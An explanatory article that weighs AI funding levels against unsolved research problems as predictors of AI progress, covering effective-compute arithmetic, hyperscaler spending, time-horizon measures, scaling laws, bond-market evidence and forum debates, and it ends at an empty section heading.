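# Funding levels and unsolved technical problems as bases for forecasting AI progress

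## How money is supposed to turn into AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but most describe a system that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Forecasters disagree about which evidence to watch. Some follow funding levels, meaning the money that companies and investors commit to AI in a given period, such as capital spending on data centers, investment rounds, and researchers' pay. Others think money is a weak guide, and instead track how fast researchers solve the technical problems that still separate current systems from the ability in question. One commonly listed problem is continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning from experience after deployment and retain what it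 learns.

The dispute is about a chain of cause and effect from spending to capability. Companies spend money on chips, on the buildings and electricity the chips need, and on researchers. The researchers use the chips for training runs, in which a model learns from data, and for experiments to find out which methods are worth using in a full training run. Better training then produces models that can do more.

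More money may not produce more capability, because any step between them can fail. A company with enough money may still be short of power, chips, memory or construction time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Experiments can also fail, and a model that scores better on tests may still lack the ability a forecaster had in mind.

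### The arithmetic of effective compute

Compute is the computation used to train, test or run AI systems. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If researchers can match last year's model with a third of last year's compute, the factor is 3. Effective compute combines the two ideas: it is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. Its yearly growth is a product of four factors:

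**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in training time × algorithmic progress**

Suppose a developer doubles its spending on hardware for its largest training run, and better chips provide 1.4 times as much computing speed per dollar. If the run lasts as long as last year's, it uses 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much physical compute. If the developer's researchers have also found methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, the run is equivalent to using 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 times as much compute with last year's methods. Two such years would give a factor of about 71.

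If the developer freezes its spending, the product falls to 4.2, so growth slows but continues. This assumes that the four factors are independent, which they probably are not. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require compute. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, points to some evidence that algorithmic innovations need growing compute. If that is right, a spending freeze would eventually lower the factor of 3 for better methods as well. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far it would fall.

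Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses "spending" in this formula to mean the purchase price of the hardware for the largest run, and multiplies it by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. A forecaster who instead counts the cost of renting chips by the hour would have to leave out the length of the run to avoid counting it twice, because the total rent already depends on it.

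The same work gives figures for the physical part. Investment in the largest run has grown by a factor of about 3 a year and training compute by about 4.6, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 for better hardware and longer runs together. Longer runs may soon stop contributing, which is why the example above gives them a factor of 1. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. It expects developers to reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029).

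Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. The studies that Bengio and colleagues cite suggest a factor of 3 a year for language models, but are consistent with anything between 2 and 6. Combined with 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, that range implies that effective compute grows by a factor of 9 to 28 a year. Over four years, total growth at the high end would be 81 times that at the low end. Even a forecaster who knew every future training budget would therefore be very unsure about effective compute.

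GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, suggests that capability can improve without an increase in training compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had typically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet Bengio and colleagues report that it did better on a range of tests.

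### Why the headline sum is not the training budget

News about AI funding mostly concerns the capital spending of the largest technology companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, though the 2026 figure rests partly on analysts' forecasts. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers.) The companies' own forecasts are a little lower. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to both Fitzgerald and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

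These totals are not exactly comparable, so a forecaster should not join them into one series. Some include Oracle, and some companies count finance leases as capital spending while others do not. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings to treat leases consistently. On that measure, capital spending by five companies grew 70% a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

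By contrast, one frontier training run cost about $500 million in compute, according to Bengio and colleagues, who cite projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. At $500 million each, the 2026 total would pay for about 1,500 runs. Developers train far fewer frontier models than that in a year, so most of the money must be spent on other things.

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of the 2026 total would fund AI infrastructure, which Silicon Canals puts at roughly $540 billion for the four largest spenders. Part of that sum pays for things other than chips. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning one, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The money also goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the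 upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

There is also a mismatch of timing. A company that buys a cluster pays at once for years of use, while a training run occupies it for a few months. If a cluster costs $8 billion and lasts four years, a three-month run takes up one sixteenth of its life, or $500 million worth. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

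Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that the leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. It puts OpenAI's share at 10–15%.

Developers also need chips for inference, which is running a trained model to answer customers' requests. Inference can use as many chips as customers will pay for. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that inference brought in "well over half" of the AI revenue of Amazon's cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Press reports of Anthropic's own projections imply total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assigns $4.1 billion of that to compute for research and training and $2.7 billion to inference.

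Even within research spending, final training runs account for a minority. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went on smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts to list on the stock exchange, with final runs taking 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. The percentages also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

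The other 90% still matters to progress, because developers find the better methods that count as algorithmic progress in the formula through experiments. So the price of the final run understates what a new model cost to develop, and aggregate capital spending greatly overstates it.

The gap also affects growth rates. Aggregate capital spending grew by a factor of about 1.9 from 2025 to 2026 in Vanguard's series. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing by a factor of about 4 a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's by a factor of about 3. If the worked example used 1.9 instead of 2, effective compute would grow 8 times a year; if it used 4, effective compute would grow 17 times. Neither input is quite right, because the formula uses growth in the hardware behind the largest run, and developers decide how much of their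 compute to give that run. A frontier run occupies only an estimated 2.5% or so of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips while it lasts, according to Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind, so the largest runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips for some years.

### How researchers measure capability

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI systems attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve for the chance of success against the human time and find where it crosses 50% or 80%. In the 2025 measurements that Bengio and colleagues cite, the best systems managed 50% on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The 80% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months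 over six years. METR, the research organization behind these measurements, has since put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). At the older pace, going from two hours to 16 would have taken 21 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend beyond that point is hard to determine.

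The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Forecasters can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks, and to keep tracking progress after the best models answer every question correctly on older ones. Its points have no natural unit, but a gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top position in September 2026 with 167 points, against 150 for GPT-5 a year before, as Epoch AI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The index doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

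Both measures use well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results often overstate practical usefulness because real work involves incomplete information, limited resources and other people.

### Cause, date and added information

Arguments about funding often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

One question is whether money causes progress, so that today's AI systems would be less capable if companies had spent half as much since 2020. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error or score to its compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). But knowing that money causes progress isn't enough to predict when that progress will happen.

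To predict from funding when a capability will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute the capability requires. If effective compute grows 8.4 times a year, developers will reach 1,000 times today's amount in a little over three years and a million times in six and a half. Nobody knows how much AGI requires, and if it depends on a method that nobody has yet invented, no amount of compute with current methods would be enough. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" but also says that scaling cannot be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive.

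The past trend in the Epoch index or in time horizons already reflects past spending, so a forecaster who extends that trend learns very little from hearing that spending grew at its usual rate. Funding data could improve the forecast when spending departs from its trend, because a change in budgets should affect capability only after a delay.

There were possible signs of such a change in late 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a Bank of America survey described in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *Will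 financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. If the cuts come, forecasters can fairly test whether spending figures improve forecasts by comparing the error of a forecast based on the capability curve alone with the error of one that also uses those figures.

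## The case that funding is a weak predictor

Some people doubt that spending figures would pass that test. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, is among the most outspoken. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Bouchard puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%", largely because of unsolved research problems. People who take near-term AGI far more seriously have made some of the same arguments about money.

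### What investors think they are buying

Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, argued that AI investment is probably in a bubble, and that effective altruists should rethink their belief in imminent AGI before it bursts. A commenter, Mjreard, replied that it was too early to consider the question settled, because markets and most AI researchers still seemed to allow at least a 10% chance.

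Another commenter, David Mathers, questioned the appeal to markets. He pointed out that high share prices do not require a 10% chance of AGI, because models that made most office workers much more productive would be extremely valuable even if they could not replace those workers. Mjreard accepted that this was possible but thought such models would be only a small step short of AGI.

Replying to Mathers, Bouchard took the point further with a comparison to chess. If computers could not play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue could play competently in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no AGI. Bouchard thinks high investment is similarly weak evidence for imminent AGI, because investors have ordinary reasons to pay for AI. The optimistic analysts whose reports Bouchard had read expected help with spreadsheets, easier online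 shopping and chatbots for customer support, and none treated AGI as a serious consideration.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance. She thinks an investment boom would be 95% likely if AGI were that close and 50% likely if it were not. Seeing a boom should raise her estimate to about 17%, while seeing no boom should cut it to about 1%. The boom is much weaker evidence than its absence would be, but anyone who would treat a lack of investment as evidence against AGI has to accept a boom as some evidence for it.

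The business press gives some support to Bouchard's account of what investors expect. Backers of Anthropic told the *Financial Times* in August 2026 that they expected it to go public at $2 trillion or more. Gerut (2026) writes in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that the company would have to earn profits like Amazon's to justify that price. Such a company would be huge, but it would be a familiar kind of business. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* adds that the price was a lower multiple of revenue than investors already paid for comparable AI companies. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) also make Mathers's point in *Pricing Transformative AI*, noting that AI companies could become very profitable by replacing labor at slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth.

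On the other side, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, counts capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Some of the bets also look too large for office software. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that its addressable market is $30 trillion a year, which is about a quarter of world output. An addressable market is what a company would earn if it captured every possible sale, so the figure is more a sales pitch than a forecast. According to a Reuters report cited in the forum thread *Invitation for bets*, Anthropic estimated its 2028 revenue at $190–200 billion, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion.

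Capital spending is harder to dismiss as a pitch, since the companies actually pay the money. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They model an AI sector that occasionally has a sudden boom in productivity, and find that a boom would have to multiply the sector's productivity by about 2.7 to explain the spending projected through 2027. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* puts the projection for 2027 at $1.09 trillion, or about 19% of US private fixed investment.

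If the firms are spending rationally, they are preparing for AI that does more than improve spreadsheets. But they may be overspending because they fear their rivals, and a 2.7-fold gain in one sector does not require machines that match people at most mental work. So Bouchard probably understates what investors hope for, but Mathers's narrower point still holds.

### Interest rates and share prices as forecasts

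If investors expected AGI soon, government bond prices should reflect it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that either prospect would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead later also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders are scarcer, so borrowers must pay more. In a simple version of the standard model:

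**real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + yearly growth in consumption**

Impatience here is the extra return that people demand just for waiting. If it is 1% and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect 5% growth instead, the rate rises to 6%. It also rises to 6% if they still expect 2% growth but see a 3% chance of extinction each year, so an observer can't tell from the rate alone which change occurred. If they expected 30% growth, the rate would be 31%, far above real rates in any rich country today.

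The three economists support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

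Chow and colleagues' argument complicates inferring AGI timelines from investment, because both signals come from investors and at the time they pointed in different directions. They consider share prices a poor guide, because extinction risk lowers the value of shares and faster growth has opposing effects on it. Companies would earn more, but higher interest rates would make those future earnings worth less today.

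Investors also can't be sure which companies would gain from AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests looking for high prices on assets that AGI needs and low prices on assets that it replaces, but the same company can belong to both groups. Nvidia designs the chips that AI developers buy, but *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum post, points out that a sufficiently capable AI could design those chips itself and leave Nvidia worthless. The post took Nvidia's value of $2.5 trillion as a sign that investors did not expect AGI. It drew the same conclusion from the valuations of OpenAI ($260 billion) and Anthropic ($61.5 billion), because the gap between them made more sense as a bet on OpenAI's famous brand than on which company would build AGI. By August 2026, Anthropic's backers had in mind a value of $2 trillion, over thirty times the figure in the post.

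There are also objections to using interest rates instead. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replied to Chow and colleagues that economic growth "is not really one thing". The effect on rates could depend heavily on the kind of growth. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, for example, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. In a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, described in robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% thought that AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

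The best evidence on how bonds react to AI comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examines US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the releases that had led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to bring forward their date for AGI.

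The fall suggests that bond investors take large effects from AI seriously. But Chow and colleagues would predict a rise if investors were coming to expect faster growth. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. They also discuss explanations in which growth expectations rise. For example, AI might shift wealth toward rich households that save more of it, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

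The result may also depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) replicated an earlier version of the finding and then looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open-weight release. When open and closed models were both included, the cumulative effect of AI releases on yields was hard to distinguish from zero.

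Even a high interest rate would be hard to interpret. The yield on 30-year US government bonds has since reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007, but a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* attributed this to causes such as tariffs and uncertainty about Treasury policy. High share prices are ambiguous too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who pay extra for AI stocks as insurance, because the stocks would do well if AI took away their other income. (AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface.) In that model, high valuations do reflect a belief in radical change, contrary to Bouchard's reading. Prices can probably show that investors care about AI, but nobody has found a reliable way to derive a date for AGI from them.

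### Two series that both rise

AI spending and AI capability have both risen steadily for years, so they are bound to be strongly correlated. The correlation is poor evidence that one predicts the other, because any two things that grow steadily over the same period will show it. The following numbers are invented:

| Year | Spending | Growth in spending | Capability score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
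| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 160 | 60% | 114 | 14 |
| 3 | 288 | 80% | 128 | 14 |
| 4 | 461 | 60% | 144 | 16 |
| 5 | 829 | 80% | 160 | 16 |

The correlation between the logarithm of spending and the score is 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation between yearly growth in spending and yearly gain in score is exactly zero. Spending grew faster in years 3 and 5 than in years 2 and 4, yet the average gain in the score was 15 points in both pairs of years. A forecaster who predicted the score from spending would do well as long as both trends continued, but she would do just as well using only the year, which correlates with the score equally closely.

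This argument weakens both sides, because a correlation that would appear whether or not funding and progress were linked is not evidence for or against a link. The zero correlation in the example is also fragile. Money takes time to have an effect, and comparing each year's growth in spending with the next year's gain in score changes the correlation to 0.5. That figure is based on only three pairs of numbers, so it means almost nothing. Real forecasters have the same problem, because the current boom has lasted only a few years and budgets have mostly gone up.

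A better test would use cases where only spending changed. Andrews and Farboodi avoid the problem in their study of bond markets by measuring changes around particular dates instead of comparing long-run trends. Scaling laws also avoid it, because researchers fit them to experiments on models of different sizes trained with similar methods.

### Advances that wait on an idea

Companies can't schedule a scientific discovery the way they schedule the construction of a data center. If AGI depends on a method that nobody has yet invented, forecasters can learn little from budgets about when it will arrive.

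Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, is the most prominent researcher Bouchard cites for this view. According to Bouchard, Sutskever has declared that the age of scaling is over and that AI has entered an age of research. His main complaint is that neural networks do not generalize well enough from what they have learned to new situations. *Invitation for bets* reports that he first made a statement of this kind in 2024 and repeated it in 2025.

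Bouchard also cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In the forum comments, Mjreard thought that people who chose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" probably had a chance above 10% in mind, but Mathers answered that people attach very different percentages to such words. The survey clearly counts against the idea that money alone will be enough, but it gives no date by which other approaches might produce AGI.

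More money might not mean more research into new ideas. In a forum discussion from October 2025, one participant had the impression that nearly all the recent investment was going into turning language models into products, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet's complaint that language models "have sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet thinks the field advanced faster in 2015 or 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. Another participant pointed out that the laboratories do a bit of every kind of work, and that Google DeepMind has published thousands of papers, many of them on fundamental science and theory. Neither participant had figures for how much the laboratories spend on basic research.

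Still, money can pay for more attempts at finding an idea. Suppose each research team independently has a 2% chance a year of finding the missing method. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 18% with ten teams and about 45% with thirty. The forecaster still has no date, but she has good reason to expect the discovery sooner. Chollet's complaint is serious, however, because teams trying variations of the same approach will tend to fail together, and tripling their number will then help much less.

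AI has kept improving on tests since Sutskever's statements, as the rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. This is evidence against the view that the end of scaling would make AI stall. It does not settle whether Sutskever was right, because new research may have produced much of the gain, and the index does not measure the kind of generalization he finds lacking.

### If funding fell

The October 2025 discussion began by asking people who expect AGI soon whether they would change their minds if the AI bubble burst. One of them replied that finance matters both as an input to AGI and as an indicator of it. It matters a lot as an input because, without cheap capital, developers might be unable to pay for new training runs. The respondent would then expect AGI significantly later, especially if scaling is the way to get there.

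The same respondent was much less sure about finance as an indicator. A crash might come from export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan or one struggling company's decision to give up on language models. None of these would be much evidence about whether AGI is feasible, and the respondent would rather look directly at what the models can do. But the respondent accepted that if a market collapse would make someone expect AGI later, rapid market growth should make them expect it sooner.

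This seems right, and it limits what both camps can claim. A forecaster who would dismiss a crash as market noise should not present the boom as a sign that AGI is near, though she can still say that the boom is paying for progress. Bouchard, for whom a crash would be "a strong signal" that optimism about AI was misplaced, has to explain why it would be, if investors were only ever buying office software. The chess comparison suggests that the answer depends on why investors left. It would be strong evidence against imminent AGI if they left because the models could not do even ordinary office work well, but very weak evidence if they left because interest rates rose.

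Other people doubted that a crash would slow progress much. One commenter on Benjamin Todd's post about a possible fall in AI stocks argued that spending cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect, and that further advances could attract new money by then. This persuaded another commenter, who had expected lower investment and weaker capabilities to reinforce each other. A third still thought that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

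*Finance and AI Timelines* predicts that a bear market would slow AI progress because investors would push developers to make money, and developers would move staff from AGI research to products such as customer service agents. A commenter answered that Google, which funds its AI research from a profitable business, had recently caught up with the leaders. The commenter also expected the American and Chinese governments to fund AI if private investors withdrew.

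None of these people thinks money is useless. Investors valued Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion when the only product it promised was superintelligence. The participant who complained about money going into products wanted more of it to go to basic research, which would make little sense unless money helped there. Even Bouchard, who expects no AGI soon at any likely level of spending, accepts that language processing has improved by "leaps and bounds" over the seven years when most of the money arrived.

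## The case that money buys progress

The case that money buys progress starts with scaling laws, which show that extra compute reliably lowers a model's error. People still disagree about how much a lower error is worth and how long developers can keep paying for it.

### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as they added compute, data or parameters. The relationship with compute held over a factor of 100 million:

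**loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)**

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Training compute has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 18 months and a millionfold increase takes nine years.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a developer can estimate how much a model will improve before paying for the training run. Few other kinds of research spending have such a predictable result.

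Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model doesn't know which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

**loss = floor + a/N^x + b/D^y**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers fitted the floor and the other constants to the results of over 400 models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute must divide the increase between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, here about 3.2.

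Researchers trained a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The final run needed no extra compute, so the gain counts as algorithmic progress. But the researchers had to train hundreds of smaller models to find this balance between model size and training text, and those experiments cost money.

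The episode also shows that scaling laws can mislead, since many developers had followed the earlier recommendation and trained very large models on too little text. Even the corrected formula becomes less accurate when researchers extrapolate far beyond the models they fitted it to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test on training runs that used up to 50 times as much compute as any run used to fit the formula. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap widened. At 4.6-fold yearly growth, training compute increases 50-fold in about two and a half years.

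### Are the returns too small?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by loss. On that definition, the compute a developer needs grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists would usually regard a problem as intractable if its compute requirements grew that fast. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in any other field people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement.

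He thinks algorithmic progress helps less than one might hope because each improvement still costs the same multiple of what the previous one cost.

Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute, but how bad that looks depends on the unit. Loss is a logarithmic measure of the probability that the model gives the correct token. On the scale that Kaplan and colleagues use, a loss of 6 means that this probability is typically about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means that it is about 1 in 20. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore makes the probability about 20 times as high. Ord allows that real-world effects may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent, so engineers can offset some of it.

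Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a more specific reply. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps H that it can complete with success rate s is:

**H = ln(s) / ln(p)**

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and a model that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. On a test of short questions, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher, although it can do tasks ten times as long.

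This reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the second model makes only a tenth as many mistakes. If a tenfold increase in compute cut mistakes by 11%, the same percentage by which it cuts loss, the tasks a model can complete would get only about 12% longer. The reply holds only if mistakes fall much faster than loss. They might, because part of the loss is a floor that no model can remove. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. Total loss falls by 5%, but the part above the floor falls by a third.

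Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments in which they gave models a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. The researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one model family.

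Models also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so the constant error rate in the formula is a simplification. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that write out their reasoning before answering did not, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100. DeepSeek got its improvement by changing how it trained the model, which a forecaster looking only at model size would have missed.

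### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute directly to the length of task that AI can complete. Their argument is the most explicit version of the claim that progress follows spending. They start with a general assumption:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the accumulated gain from better algorithms. A × C is therefore effective compute. F can be almost any smooth function. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by ε%, then:

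**growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)**

Next they need to explain where better algorithms come from. They borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas, with the compute spent on experiments, E, as the only input:

**yearly increase in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow quickly, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up, until A^β is growing as fast as E^λ. From then on:

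**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

The last step assumes that developers always divide their research compute between experiments and training in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, which gives:

**growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute**

Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If both rates were constant, ε must have been constant too. As long as ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

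To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes that the developer trained with the same methods, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in performance. The researchers estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

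The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points. It explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is inefficient for the largest model. After the researchers corrected for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the R² rose to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, a much bigger improvement than an 11% cut in loss.

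The result agrees fairly well with OpenAI's history. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which implies the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. From 2018 to 2025, the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

But the test shows only that more compute lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay the same. The claim that progress follows spending also depends heavily on the idea that better algorithms come from experimental compute, which the test does not show. The same slope implies that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 37, so the data only weakly constrain the rate.

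Researchers matter as well as compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include researchers in their model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, even if hiring continues at its old pace. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. If one occurred, the forecast would fail from then on.

### The 2033 forecast and the results of 2026

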